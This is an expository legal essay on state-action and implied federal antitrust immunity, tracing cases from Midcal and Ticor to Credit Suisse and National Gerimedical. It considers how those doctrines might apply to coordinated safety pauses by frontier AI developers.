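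A federal agency could not have supplied that command. Courts grant state-action immunity out of respect for the choice of a separate government, whereas a federal agency belongs to the government that passed the Sherman Act and has only the powers that Congress gave it. Its approval protects a company only if a federal statute gives the approval that effect, expressly or by implication. Where the statute is silent, a court applies the four factors from *Credit Suisse*. Encouragement from officials is not enough. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), oil companies that had bought surplus petrol to support its price argued that federal officials had known about the purchases and gone along with them. The Supreme Court said that even tacit approval would not have given the companies immunity, because they had not followed the procedure Congress had set for obtaining it.

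### The two Midcal conditions

*Parker* protected state officials. The U.S. Supreme Court later explained in *Patrick v. Burget* (1988) that private companies needed some protection too, because a state could not run a programme that restrained competition among companies if anyone could sue them for taking part. The difficulty was protecting those companies without letting a state simply license a cartel.

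The Court set out its solution in a dispute about wine prices. California required wine producers and wholesalers to file their resale prices with the state, and wholesalers had to sell to retailers at those prices. If a producer had not set prices by contract, wholesalers had to post them, and one wholesaler's posted price bound all the others in the same trading area. A wholesaler that sold for less risked a fine or the loss of its licence. In 1978 the state charged Midcal Aluminum, a distributor in southern California, with selling 27 cases for less than the Gallo winery's scheduled price. Midcal admitted the charge and asked a state court to stop the system.

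In the U.S. Supreme Court's *California Retail Liquor Dealers Assn. v. Midcal Aluminum* (1980), Midcal won. The Court drew two conditions from its earlier cases:

- **Clear articulation.** The restraint must be "one clearly articulated and affirmatively expressed as state policy".
- **Active supervision.** The state itself must actively supervise the policy.

California met the first condition because its legislature had clearly said it wanted to allow this kind of price fixing, but it failed the second. The state did not set prices, check whether they were reasonable, regulate the terms of the contracts or monitor the market. It only punished merchants who departed from prices that other merchants had chosen. The Court refused to let a state shield a private arrangement with a "gauzy cloak of state involvement". In a parallel case about spirits, the California Supreme Court had noted that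 five leading brands of gin all sold for $4.89 a bottle under such a system.

Midcal shows that enforcing prices is different from supervising them. California had given the price schedules the force of law, which made them more harmful to competition but did not make them the state's own. The Court said that California's system would have been immune if the state had taken over liquor distribution altogether, as some states had.

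### How specific the legislature must be

For a time the Court made the first condition easier to meet. It had denied immunity for lawyers' minimum fees in *Goldfarb v. Virginia State Bar* (1975) because Virginia had not compelled them. Ten years later, it held in *Southern Motor Carriers v. United States* that permission could be enough, and in *Hallie v. Eau Claire* it asked whether harm to competition was a foreseeable result of the statute. Almost any broad power can foreseeably harm competition in some circumstances, so lower courts could find immunity in statutes passed by legislatures that had probably never considered such harm.

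The Court faced the problem again in a case about a Georgia hospital merger. A 1941 statute let local governments create hospital authorities that could acquire hospitals, according to the summary in Willamette Law Online's *FTC v. Phoebe Putney Health System, Inc* (2013). The authority for Albany and Dougherty County owned one of the county's two hospitals and had private nonprofit corporations manage it. When the authority decided to buy the other hospital and lease it to an affiliate of the same managers, the FTC and the state of Georgia sought an injunction, according to Justia's *Fed. Trade Comm'n v. Phoebe Putney Health Sys., Inc* (2013). The trial judge dismissed the case.

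The justices ruled 9–0 that the deal had no immunity, according to SCOTUSblog's *Federal Trade Commission v. Phoebe Putney Health System, Inc* (2013). A state meets the clear-articulation condition only if displacing competition is the "inherent, logical, or ordinary result" of the power it has granted. According to the National Law Review's summary of the reasoning, the power to buy hospitals does not ordinarily reduce competition. A hospital authority could use it to open a hospital where there was none, or to buy one of many in a large city. The statute let the authority buy hospitals but did not express a policy of letting it buy its only competitor.

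The legislature still does not have to describe the exact harm it is willing to accept, but it has to grant a power that normally displaces competition, such as the power to fix rates or to decide how many firms may enter a market. Twenty states supported the FTC, according to Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides FTC v. Phoebe Putney Health System, Inc*. The doctrine is meant to protect states, but under a loose test a state could accidentally exempt someone from antitrust law by passing an ordinary enabling statute.

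### Power that nobody used

*Patrick v. Burget* concerned the only hospital in Astoria, an Oregon city of about 10,000 people. Most of the hospital's doctors were employees or partners of a private clinic. After the surgeon Timothy Patrick turned down a partnership there and set up a competing practice, the clinic's doctors stopped working with him and referred patients to surgeons as far as 50 miles away. They later began a peer review, in which doctors judge a colleague's competence, to end his right to practise at the hospital. One of the clinic's partners chaired the review committee, and Patrick resigned before it reached a decision. A jury awarded him $650,000, which the trial court trebled. The appeals court accepted that there was substantial evidence that the doctors had acted in bad faith, but held that they were immune because Oregon required hospitals to carry out peer review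 and supervised the process.

The U.S. Supreme Court reinstated the antitrust claims after examining the powers of each supposed supervisor. Oregon's health agency could check that a hospital had a review procedure but could not overturn its results. The state medical board received notice when a doctor lost hospital privileges but could not restore them. Oregon's courts might not have been able to hear such cases, and at most would have asked whether the procedure was reasonable and some evidence supported the outcome. The Court required state officials to "have and exercise power to review particular anticompetitive acts" and to disapprove those that conflict with state policy.

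The doctors also argued that peer review protects patients and that nobody would take part if they risked treble damages. The Court told them to take this argument to Congress. Congress had already passed a statute in 1986 protecting peer reviewers who followed fair procedures, but it came too late to protect the doctors in Astoria. A good safety reason for joint conduct therefore does not help establish state-action immunity, just as it does little to justify an agreement under the rule of reason.

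Unlike the Oregon officials, the state officials in the U.S. Supreme Court's *FTC v. Ticor Title Ins. Co.* (1992) had the necessary power, but they had barely used it. Title insurers protect property buyers against the risk that the seller did not own the property. They search the public records before insuring a buyer. In several states, insurers set common fees for this work through private rating bureaus that the states had licensed. The bureaus filed the fees with state insurance officials, and a fee took effect unless an official rejected it within a set period, such as 30 days.

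The FTC found that officials in Wisconsin and Montana had at most checked the arithmetic in the filings, and had not looked at some of them at all. In 1971 Wisconsin's insurance commissioner asked a bureau to justify a fee increase. The bureau did not provide the justification until 1978, and it charged the new fee in the meantime. In Arizona, the insurance department announced a full investigation of the bureau there in 1980 but never carried it out.

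The appeals court had granted immunity in all four states at issue because each had a programme with staff, money and legal powers. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed by six votes to three for Wisconsin and Montana and told the appeals court to reconsider the other two states. It held that the "mere potential for state supervision" cannot replace a decision by the state. When private parties propose a price and the state can only veto it, the defendant must show that officials took the steps needed to determine the details. The Court did not ask whether the state had regulated well, so a state may approve a foolish or inefficient price if its officials actually decide to approve it.

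Regulators' inaction weighed against immunity in *Ticor*, but in *United States v. National Association of Securities Dealers* three decades without an SEC rule supported it. The facts differ in part, because the SEC had discussed the disputed contracts in its reports, whereas Wisconsin's officials had hardly read the filings. The Court was also answering different legal questions. In the securities case it asked whether Congress had left a subject to the agency, which can be true even if the agency has not acted. In *Ticor* it asked who had made a particular decision, and when officials do not look at a price, the companies have set it themselves.

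The dissenters thought this was unfair to the companies. Justice O'Connor wrote that two insurers could do the same thing in two states with identical statutes and learn years later that one was immune and the other owed treble damages because its regulator had been less diligent. A company cannot control its regulator and may not know how closely anyone has read its filing. Justice Scalia, who joined the majority, conceded that the rule would cause litigation and drive companies out of some state programmes. These are real drawbacks, but the alternative would have protected price fixing that no public official had examined, and Wisconsin, Montana and 34 other states told the Court that they did not want that protection.

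### A state board run by dentists

In many occupations, the regulators compete with the people they regulate. By statute, North Carolina's dental board had eight members. Dentists elected six practising dentists, dental hygienists elected one member, and the governor appointed one to represent consumers. No public official had statutory power to remove the elected members.

Dentists in the state began whitening teeth in the 1990s and earned substantial fees from it. By 2003, non-dentists were offering the service for less. Dentists complained to the board, mostly about the low prices and seldom about any danger to customers. A dentist on the board led the investigation, and the hygienist and consumer members took no part. From 2006 the board sent at least 47 letters ordering whitening businesses and manufacturers to stop, often warning that practising dentistry without a licence was a crime.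 It also told shopping centres that whitening kiosks on their premises were breaking the law, and the whitening businesses left the market.

The statute did not specify whether whitening counted as dentistry. The board sent letters instead of proposing a formal rule, which a state commission would have reviewed, or asking a court for an injunction. As a result, no independent official considered the question. The FTC charged the board with excluding competitors, and the board answered that it was immune because it was a state agency.

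The U.S. Supreme Court rejected this defence by six votes to three in *North Carolina State Board of Dental Examiners v. Federal Trade Commission* (2015). It held that a state board needs active supervision if "a controlling number of decisionmakers are active market participants" in the occupation it regulates. The need for supervision depends on the risk that a body's members will serve their own interests, perhaps without noticing, rather than on the name the state gives the body. A board of competitors poses much the same risk as a trade association.

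Under *Hallie*, towns and cities do not need supervision when they restrict competition themselves, because voters can remove their leaders, and those leaders deal with many subjects and have no private stake in fixing prices. The dental board had none of these features. The Court also had a reason to be strict at the outset, because it had ruled in *Columbia v. Omni Outdoor Advertising* (1991) that a body with immunity keeps it even if officials conspired with a private company or acted from bad motives. Since a plaintiff cannot defeat immunity later by proving self-interest, the structure of the scheme has to guard against self-interest in advance.

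Since the board did not claim that anyone had supervised it, the Court had no system to judge. But it listed the few requirements that apply in every case:

1. The supervisor must review the substance of the decision, and not just the procedure that led to it.
2. The supervisor must have power to veto or modify the particular decision.
3. The supervisor must actually use that power to reach a decision.
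4. The supervisor must not be an active participant in the market.

Beyond these minimums, the test is flexible. The state need not take part in daily operations, as long as its review gives "realistic assurance" that the conduct serves state policy and not merely the interests of the people engaged in it.

Justice Alito, writing for the three dissenters, thought the case should have ended once the Court saw that the legislature had created the board and defined its powers. He pointed out that states had staffed medical and dental boards with practitioners since before 1890, and that the raisin programme in *Parker* was designed to benefit raisin growers. He expected judges to struggle to decide which agencies were too close to the industries they regulated. His history is persuasive, but his rule would seem to let a state protect almost any trade association by turning it into an agency.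 *Parker* also differs from the North Carolina case because a commission appointed by the governor approved the growers' proposals, whereas nobody outside the profession approved the dental board's actions.

### What the FTC's staff and later courts added

State officials asked the FTC how to comply, and in October 2015 its staff published guidance that does not bind the courts or the Commission. According to the FTC (2015), a board member is an active market participant if she is licensed by the board or provides a service it regulates. An orthodontist on a dental board counts even if she never whitens teeth, and so does a dentist who has paused her practice to serve. This holds whether the governor or the profession chose the member.

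A controlling number can also be less than a majority. In one of the guidance's examples, a board has four ordinary members and three electricians, and a new rule needs five votes. The four cannot pass a rule without an electrician's vote, so the electricians have a veto and the board needs supervision. The board may also need supervision if the four could outvote the electricians but routinely defer to them.

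The staff said that a supervisor must review a restraint before it takes effect, which the Court had not stated in 2015. They look for a supervisor who gathered the relevant facts, judged the merits against the standards that the legislature set, and explained the result in writing. They would not accept as a supervisor an attorney general who only gives advice, an official who has one vote among many, or an agency with full powers that approves whatever it receives. The staff also reminded states that they could avoid the problem by making a board only advisory or by appointing people with no financial interest in the occupation.

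Some states changed their procedures. In one, the National Law Review reported, the public health commissioner now receives any complaint about the decisions of sixteen boards. She has fifteen days to declare a decision merely "proposed", after which she can modify or reject it. That gives her the power that immunity requires, but under *Ticor* a decision she lets stand without examining it would probably still not be immune.

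Courts have applied the 2015 ruling to newer kinds of business. A federal trial judge refused to dismiss a private suit over the Texas Medical Board's rules on telemedicine, Mondaq noted. The most instructive appellate decision is *Chamber of Commerce v. City of Seattle*, from the federal appeals court for the western states in 2018. Seattle had passed an ordinance that let drivers for companies such as Uber bargain collectively over their pay. Washington's statutes said that cities could regulate for-hire transport without federal antitrust liability. The court still found no immunity, because the statutes covered what passengers pay for rides and did not clearly authorise private parties to agree on what drivers pay a company for finding them passengers. The ordinance also failed the second condition, because the state itself must supervise private parties who fix prices, and here a city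 official would have reviewed the agreements. A general statement that antitrust law does not apply therefore does not protect conduct that the scheme's terms fail to cover.

If a judge refuses to dismiss a case on the basis of this immunity, the defendant may have to go through the whole lawsuit before a higher court considers the claim. In *SmileDirectClub v. Battle* (2021), a dispute over Georgia's rules for dental scans, the full appeals court for the southeastern states held that members of the dental board could not immediately appeal such a refusal. Several other appeals courts take the same view.

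### A checklist for any state scheme

The answers to these questions, taken in order, show whether a state scheme protects private conduct from federal antitrust law.

1. **Did the government impose the restraint by itself?** If a legislature fixes a limit and companies merely obey it, there may be no agreement to challenge. In *Fisher v. Berkeley* (1986), the U.S. Supreme Court held that landlords who complied with a city's rent control had not conspired with each other. If companies chose any of the terms, go on.
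2. **Does a state statute cover this conduct?** Find the provision and ask whether less competition is the ordinary result of using it. A general power to make contracts or buy property is not enough.
3. **Who made the decision?** Private companies need supervision, and so does a public board that active market participants control. A city acting for itself usually does not.
4. **Who supervised it?** The supervisor must act for the state and have no business in the affected market.
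5. **Could the supervisor change this decision?** The power must extend to the substance of the particular restraint. A right to receive reports, give advice or check procedures does not qualify.
6. **Did the supervisor use that power?** Look for a record of the facts considered and a reasoned decision, preferably in writing and from before the restraint took effect. Silence does not count as approval unless there is evidence of a real review.

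A scheme that fails at the second, fourth, fifth or sixth question gives private companies no state-action immunity. They may still win the case, because the plaintiff must prove an unreasonable restraint of trade.

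## The case that broad regulation displaces antitrust law

State-action immunity requires an official to have reviewed the particular restraint. Federal regulation may protect companies on easier terms, depending on how broadly courts read *Credit Suisse*. The SEC had detailed rules on the conduct in that case, so the Supreme Court did not have to decide how much less would have been enough. Kling (2011), in *Securities Regulation in the Shadow of the Antitrust Laws*, a defence of the decision published in the Yale Law Journal, compares three possible standards:

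- **Affirmative approval.** Companies are immune only if the regulator has adopted a rule that permits the conduct.
- **Some regulation.** Companies are immune if the regulator has adopted a rule on the conduct, whether the rule permits or prohibits it.
- **Active review.** Companies are immune if the regulator has jurisdiction over the conduct and is actively studying its merits, even if it has made no rule.

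*Credit Suisse* ruled out the affirmative-approval standard, because the banks won even though the SEC disapproved of their alleged conduct. Kling argues for active review, the broadest of the three standards. He points out that the SEC already opposed the practices in *Gordon* and *NASD* when the Court granted immunity. In *Pan American*, the Court ordered the antitrust complaint dismissed even though the aviation regulator had asked the Attorney General to sue the airlines.

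### Why defenders prefer regulators to juries

Kling's policy argument builds on two points from the Court's decisions, that the SEC has more expertise than a jury and that it considers more than competition. He adds that the SEC can revise a rule as it learns more, whereas a jury hears only one dispute. Securities law also sometimes allows banks to steady the price of newly issued shares, and a court used to condemning agreements that affect prices might undervalue the benefit.

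The Securities Exchange Act also bars the SEC from adopting a rule that burdens competition unless the burden is necessary or appropriate to serve the Act's purposes. The SEC must explain a new rule's effect on competition, and a court can review the explanation. Kling concludes that antitrust suits add little to these limits.

The Global Antitrust Institute (2018), a research centre at George Mason University, made a similar argument in a comment to the Justice Department. Its scholars include a former FTC commissioner, Joshua Wright, and a federal appeals judge, Douglas Ginsburg. The institute says courts should decide implied immunity by weighing the benefits of antitrust suits against their harms, considering how often judges and juries wrongly condemn the kind of conduct at issue and how well regulation already deals with it. If mistakes are common and the regulation works, the institute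 argues, adding antitrust suits does more harm than good.

Kling also expects juries to award too much, even against companies that broke the rules. Suppose, with invented numbers, a violation caused $10 million of harm and a jury is equally likely to overestimate or underestimate it by $20 million. The high estimate is $30 million, but the low one is zero because a jury cannot award a negative amount. The average award is therefore $15 million before the court triples it. This bias matters most when the true harm is small, as Kling thinks it usually is in securities markets, where investors can choose among thousands of similar investments.

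### How antitrust suits could weaken regulation

Kling's most original argument is that the threat of antitrust suits can make a regulator too lenient. Some forms of a practice may be harmful and others useful. The regulator can ban the practice, permit all of it, or write a detailed rule that separates the useful forms from the harmful ones. Kling assigns these options values of zero, A and B, respectively, and assumes that B > A > 0.

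The regulator can grant blanket permission immediately. It has only a probability Q of finishing the detailed rule before a court decides a pending antitrust case. If it misses that deadline and has no immunity rule to hold off the suit, the court will ban the practice with probability P. The expected value of attempting the detailed rule is then:

Q × B + (1 − Q) × (1 − P) × A

With invented values of 10 for B, 6 for A, 40 per cent for Q and 70 per cent for P, the attempt is worth 4 + 1.08, or 5.08. That is less than the 6 the regulator can get by permitting everything, so a regulator that wants the best result will permit the harmful forms too. Under the active-review standard, the practice stays legal while the regulator works, so the attempt is worth 4 + 3.6, or 7.6, and the regulator writes the detailed rule. Broad immunity could therefore lead to stricter regulation.

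The effect is weaker if the regulator has more time. Kling adds a second period to the model. If the regulator started a detailed rule, it will certainly have finished it by then, but if it granted blanket permission, it cannot replace it. With the same numbers, blanket permission is worth 12 over the two periods and attempting the detailed rule is worth 15.08, so the regulator attempts the detailed rule even without broad immunity. The problem persists mainly where a detailed rule would take a long time, a court would probably ban the practice, and blanket permission is nearly as good as the detailed rule. The model assumes that the regulator serves the public, which critics of broad immunity doubt.

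### Fees for borrowing shares

An investor who expects a share's price to fall can sell it short by borrowing the share, selling it, and hoping to buy a replacement for less before having to return it. Financial firms called prime brokers find and lend the shares, charging more for scarce ones. Electronic Trading Group, a short seller, alleged that since April 2000 prime brokers had agreed on which shares to label hard to borrow and had fixed minimum fees for lending them.

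The antitrust claim failed in the Second Circuit's *Electronic Trading Group, LLC v. Banc of America Securities LLC* (2009). The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, held that the brokers were immune even though the SEC did not regulate borrowing fees. It acknowledged that the short seller would win if the question were whether the SEC actively regulated those fees. The brokers would win if the question were whether short selling was central to securities regulation. The outcome therefore depended on how broadly the judges defined the subject of each *Credit Suisse* factor, and they defined it differently for different factors:

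- **Core area.** They considered short selling as a whole.
- **Authority.** They considered the brokers' role in short selling and the fees. General provisions of securities law gave the SEC authority over both, although none of those provisions mentions borrowing fees.
- **Use.** They considered only the brokers' role. A 2004 SEC rule requires a broker to borrow the shares, or have reasonable grounds to believe it can, before accepting a short sale. The SEC had also held a public roundtable on share lending, which ended on the day the judges heard the appeal.
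- **Conflict.** They considered the alleged price fixing itself.

The judges found an actual conflict because brokers exchange information about the availability and price of shares to comply with the 2004 rule. As in *Credit Suisse*, fear of a jury's mistakes would discourage these useful conversations. The judges also found a potential conflict because the SEC might regulate the fees in the future. It did not matter to them that securities law, like antitrust law, did not permit the brokers to fix fees together.

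This went further than *Credit Suisse*, in which the SEC had made rules about the disputed sales practices. In the short-selling case, a rule on a related subject was enough. The potential-conflict reasoning is broader still, since a defendant could use it whenever an agency has a power it has not yet exercised. In May 2010, the Supreme Court declined to review the decision, which does not mean that the justices agreed with it.

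### A rule that emptied a clearinghouse

A futures exchange needs a clearinghouse, which stands between buyers and sellers and covers the loss if one of them fails to pay. In 2003 a new company, U.S. Futures Exchange, was preparing an electronic exchange to compete with the Chicago Board of Trade, which still relied on floor trading. The new company negotiated with the clearinghouse that the Board used, because the contracts already held there would give it a ready supply of business. The Board then proposed a rule moving its open contracts to a clearinghouse run by another competitor, the Chicago Mercantile Exchange. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates these markets, approved the rule. The new exchange opened in February 2004 and failed.

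The company sued, and in *U.S. Futures Exchange v. Board of Trade of the City of Chicago* (2020), Judge Manion held for the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court in Chicago, that the rule was immune. The CFTC had power over exchange rules and clearinghouses, and it had spent more than a month on the proposal and considered over a dozen comment letters. Its statute required it to consider the aims of antitrust law and try to use the least anticompetitive means. It had accepted the possible harm to competition because it expected larger gains from innovation, and an antitrust ruling against the rule would have overturned that judgment.

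The company argued that the four factors from *Credit Suisse* applied only to securities. Manion replied that the test "applies across regulatory boundaries", although its result may vary by industry. This is the most useful statement in the opinion for a company in a newly regulated industry. The outcome was more conventional. The CFTC had approved the disputed rule, so the affirmative-approval standard would probably have protected the Board too.

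Manion contrasted the case with *American Agriculture Movement v. Board of Trade of Chicago* (1992), in which the same appeals court had refused immunity for an emergency measure by the Board. The CFTC's staff had looked into that measure informally and privately, and the agency had taken no official action. In the later case, the Board could have certified its clearing rule without the CFTC's approval. It asked for approval anyway, which legally required the CFTC to decide and gave the Board much stronger grounds for immunity.

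The lawsuit spent fifteen years in the trial courts, so immunity did not end the case early. The Seventh Circuit refused to reconsider its ruling a month later, as Atkinson (2020) reported in *7th Circ. Won't Rethink Chicago Exchanges' Antitrust Row*.

### Overlap and weaker deterrence

Critics of *Credit Suisse* warned of such extensions immediately. Sharfman (2007), in *Credit Suisse, Regulatory Immunity, and the Shrinking Scope of Antitrust*, wrote that "mere regulatory overlap" might now be enough to defeat an antitrust claim. He expected drug makers, broadcasters, energy companies, airlines and railways to claim immunity because they too had federal regulators. He also thought it strange that a federal agency could confer immunity more easily than a state, which has to articulate its policy clearly.

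Robinson and Gans (2007), in *Has the Supreme Court Given Regulated Industries Implied Immunity*, argued for a narrower reading, in which a defendant must show both regulatory oversight and a clear inconsistency between antitrust law and the regulation. Most later decisions fit this reading better than Sharfman's prediction. Weinstein (2019) found that *Credit Suisse* had little effect in most regulated markets but widened immunity in finance. Finance is different because, as the short-selling case shows, once judges accept that a future rule could create a conflict, the inconsistency requirement rules out very few claims of immunity.

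The critics also worry that companies will break the law more often if fewer people can sue them. Weinstein considers the SEC and CFTC unprepared, and often unwilling, to take over the job of protecting competition. Kling answers that investors are the customers of financial firms, so an agency that protects investors will usually protect competition too. He also thinks treble damages are unnecessary in these cases. The law triples damages partly because many conspirators are never caught, but a regulator that is actively reviewing a practice already knows about it. If a conspiracy is hidden, the regulator cannot be reviewing it, so the companies have no immunity.

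This answer works well where the regulator has studied the disputed conduct itself, but less well in the short-selling case, because the SEC's rule and roundtable did not focus on borrowing fees. A regulator can watch brokers closely for years and still miss an agreement about what they charge. Kling accepts that the SEC may miss individual violations, but he thinks its power to suspend firms and the threat of criminal penalties are enough to deter them.

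A regulator may also become too friendly with the companies it supervises, a problem known as capture. Lambert (2007), in *Credit Suisse and "Sector Regulation"*, prefers this risk to that of abusive lawsuits. He argues that voters and politicians can put pressure on an agency, while plaintiffs' lawyers answer to nobody and may pursue a weak case to get a settlement. He concedes that capture is more likely when the victims are scattered and hard to organise, as individual investors are.

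Kling adds, correctly, that a captured agency could protect the companies it favors under any of the three standards by formally approving what they do. But it would have to do so in public, give reasons and defend them in court. Under active review, it could protect them by studying the subject and never reaching a decision, and courts are much more deferential when they review an agency's failure to make a rule.

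### What a broad reading would mean for an AI regulator

Neither appeals court considered AI, so applying their reasoning to frontier developers is an inference. Suppose Congress creates an agency with power to approve, change or forbid joint safety work. The agency writes detailed rules on how developers share incident reports, but none on pauses. Several developers then agree to a coordinated pause, and their subscribers sue under Section 1.

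Following the Second Circuit, the developers could describe the core area as AI safety and cite the incident rules as evidence that the agency supervises their cooperation. They could also argue that antitrust liability would conflict with the agency's oversight, because a conversation about a model's dangerous abilities might be either the kind of report the agency wants or evidence of an agreement to delay a product. If developers feared that a jury would choose the second explanation, they would report less. The agency might also authorise pauses later. A judge who accepted these arguments could dismiss the suit even though the agency had never ordered or approved the pause.

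The developers would be safer if they submitted the agreement for a decision, as the Chicago Board of Trade did with its rule. Formal approval might also help them under a separate doctrine. Sagers writes in *The Doctrine of Implied Repeal and the Federal Instrumentality Rule* that courts have usually exempted private parties who act at a federal agency's direction or with its approval. *Socony-Vacuum* suggests that informal encouragement would not be enough.

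Some of the arguments for broad immunity fit AI poorly. Kling assumes that competition among thousands of securities keeps the harm from most restraints small, but only a handful of companies build frontier models. The Global Antitrust Institute accepts that courts can condemn cartels with little risk of error, and a pause looks more like a cartel than a conversation between a bank and an investor does. That resemblance would make the developers' case for immunity harder but would not rule it out, since the defendants in *Gordon* were immune even though they had openly fixed prices.

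Congress could settle much of this in advance. Lee (2015), in *The Implied Antitrust Immunity Analysis of Credit Suisse v. Billing*, proposes that legislators apply the four factors when they create regulation that might displace antitrust law, and tries the method on health insurance in Massachusetts. Legislators drafting an AI statute could apply the factors separately to shared testing and to pauses, and write the answers into the statute.

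## The case that only power used over the conduct counts

If Congress leaves those answers out of a statute, subscribers who sue AI developers can argue for a narrower rule than the Second Circuit's, under which a company is immune only if a regulator has power over the challenged conduct and has used it in a way that an antitrust ruling would contradict. Oversight of the rest of the company's business would not make it immune, nor would officials' approval of what it did. *Credit Suisse* offers some support for this rule. Competition Policy International, a publisher of antitrust commentary, quotes the opinion as making immunity depend partly on "the relation of the specific conduct at issue to both sets of laws". Older decisions support the rule more strongly, and the most useful one for AI involved a body that could only give advice.

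### A hospital built against the planners' advice

In the early 1970s Congress worried that hospitals were building too much. A Senate committee wrote in 1974 that health care "does not respond to classic marketplace forces", partly because insurers paid so many of the bills. It cited a study predicting more than 67,000 unneeded hospital beds by 1975. Congress then passed the National Health Planning and Resources Development Act of 1974, which divided health planning among local, state and federal bodies.

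The federal health secretary issued guidelines, and local agencies did the planning. An agency could be a public body or a private nonprofit corporation, and its board had a majority of consumers and at least 40 per cent health care providers. It wrote plans for its area and had to seek help from people and companies there in carrying them out, but only "to the extent practicable". It had no regulatory power over providers. Congress wanted the states to have that power, by requiring a state "certificate of need" to build a hospital. States that stayed out of the scheme lost some federal grants.

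Kansas City's agency, the Mid-America Health Systems Agency, was a private corporation that received federal funding. It concluded that the area had too many acute-care hospital beds and announced that it would approve no more. National Gerimedical, a private hospital planning to open there, therefore never asked for approval. It did not legally need approval, because Missouri had not yet set up a state agency with authority over hospital construction. The hospital opened in 1978.

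Blue Cross, a nonprofit insurer, refused to accept National Gerimedical as a participating hospital. Blue Cross paid participating hospitals directly for the full cost of treating its subscribers. When a subscriber went to any other hospital, it paid only 80 per cent, and the money went to the patient. Every other acute-care hospital in Blue Cross's area participated. Blue Cross based its refusal on a policy it had announced in 1976, which required new hospitals to meet a clear need and denied reimbursement to projects without the planning agency's approval. The hospital sued under the Sherman Act, alleging a wrongful refusal to deal and a conspiracy between Blue Cross and the agency.

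The trial court and the appeals court held that Blue Cross was immune. They reasoned that the Act's goals would fail if private parties who tried to carry out the agencies' plans could face antitrust liability.

In *National Gerimedical Hospital v. Blue Cross* (1981), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously reversed. Justice Powell first found no specific conflict between the two statutes. No regulator had compelled or approved the insurer's refusal, which was "a spontaneous response to the finding of an advisory planning body". The planning body had not formally asked Blue Cross to turn the hospital away. Even if it had, Blue Cross would only have been following the advice of a private organization, although one the federal government had created and funded. Powell called the body's private status crucial, because courts are especially reluctant to infer immunity when no governmental entity has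 considered a business decision's effect on competition.

Blue Cross's claim to immunity was weaker still because it had taken on a job that the planners had not given it. In its plan, the agency wanted insurers to reward efficient hospitals, but it left control of new construction to "an appropriate review agency". Congress had also made the local agencies' approval a condition of spending under certain federal programmes, which shows that it could give their views legal force when it wanted to. Immunity for Blue Cross would have given a recommendation more force than Congress intended.

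Blue Cross also argued more broadly that if Congress thought competition did not work in health care, it may have meant to exempt everything private parties did in response to the planning process. The Court conceded that this argument had some force. But it had refused such blanket exemptions in shipping and electricity, where Congress had also replaced some competition with regulation. In addition, Congress had amended the Act in 1979 to favour competition wherever it could improve quality, cost or access.

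The decision did not rule out immunity in every case involving an advisory body. In a footnote, Powell wrote that immunity might be necessary where an agency had "expressly advocated a form of cost-saving cooperation among providers". The federal government supported the hospital but had told the Court that some activities must be immune if the planning agencies were to do their work. A congressman had said in 1978 that providers who voluntarily helped the agencies should not face antitrust suits. The Court did not decide whether such cooperation was immune, or whether Blue Cross had violated the Sherman Act. It told the trial court to consider the economic context of the refusal.

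The main holding weighs against immunity for AI developers who act on the findings of a body that can only advise, as CAISI does when it tests models. Suppose such a body reports that one model has dangerous abilities, and several developers then agree to stop work on similar models. The report would bind nobody, so antitrust liability for the agreement would not contradict any regulator's order. If the body had expressly urged the developers to pause together, they could cite Powell's footnote. But Powell was describing a statute that relied on voluntary cooperation to carry out its plans, in an industry where Congress had found that competition often worked badly, so the footnote would help them little without a similar statute for AI.

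### Choices that a regulator leaves to companies

The Otter Tail Power Company lost its antitrust case even though, unlike Blue Cross, it could point to a regulator with power over its refusal. Otter Tail sold electricity to homes and businesses in 465 towns in Minnesota and the Dakotas under franchises that lasted 10 to 20 years. Each town could generally support only one distribution network, so competition took place mainly when a franchise ran out and the town could replace Otter Tail with its own network.

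A new municipal network had to buy power wholesale, and Otter Tail owned the only lines available to deliver it. When Elbow Lake in Minnesota and Hankinson in North Dakota voted to start their own networks, the company refused to sell them power or to carry other suppliers' power to them over its lines, a service known as wheeling. The Justice Department sued under Section 2 of the Sherman Act, which forbids monopolisation and, unlike Section 1, applies to a company acting alone.

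In *Otter Tail Power Co. v. United States* (1973), the U.S. Supreme Court voted four to three to reject a utility's argument that it was immune from antitrust law because the Federal Power Commission could order it to connect its lines to a town's network. The Commission had filed a brief supporting the company. The original bills would have required utilities to carry power for anyone who reasonably asked, and let the Commission order them to do so. Congress removed both provisions to preserve "the voluntary action of the utilities", leaving the Commission with the power to order a connection if a company refused to make one voluntarily. The Commission could consider competition when deciding whether to order one, but competition did not determine the decision. The Court concluded that judges should hesitate to infer immunity where business judgment, and not "regulatory coercion", governs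 a relationship in the first instance.

The Court then checked whether the trial judge's order conflicted with anything the Commission had done. The Commission had no power to order wheeling, so the judge could order it without contradicting the agency. The Commission did have power over connections, but it had used that power to make Otter Tail connect to Elbow Lake, which was consistent with the judge's order. The order also left Otter Tail's rates and terms subject to the Commission's approval. Otter Tail warned that the judge and the Commission might later disagree about another town. The Court called this "only a potential conflict" and said it could deal with a real one if it arose.

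A plaintiff could use this passage against the potential-conflict reasoning in the Second Circuit's short-selling decision. *Gordon* also protected an agency's freedom to change its mind, but the SEC had long regulated the commissions at issue there and had never regulated the borrowing fees in the short-selling case. Under *Otter Tail*, an agency's unused power is a reason to postpone the question of conflict, which does not help a defendant seeking dismissal.

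Justice Stewart, dissenting in part in *Otter Tail Power Co. v. United States*, called the ruling a misapplication of the Sherman Act to a highly regulated natural monopoly. Two justices did not take part, and the majority had only four votes. But eight years later, all the justices joined the opinion in *National Gerimedical*, which relied on *Otter Tail*.

### Officials who encouraged an agreement

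Companies can sometimes point to requests from officials to cooperate, as well as to a general regulator. The oil companies in *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940) had an unusually good record of such requests. After drillers discovered the huge East Texas field in 1930, the price of crude oil fell as low as 10 or 15 cents a barrel. In 1933 Congress passed the National Industrial Recovery Act, which allowed industries to adopt codes of fair competition and immunized conduct approved through that process. The Secretary of the Interior, who administered the oil industry's code, told an industry committee that their task was to "stabilize the oil industry upon a profitable basis".

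In July 1934 he wrote to Charles Arnott, a vice-president of Socony-Vacuum, about price wars among petrol sellers. He asked and authorised Arnott to appoint local committees that would negotiate to "stabilize the price level". Federal officials worked closely with Arnott's organisation, which grew to more than fifty state and local committees.

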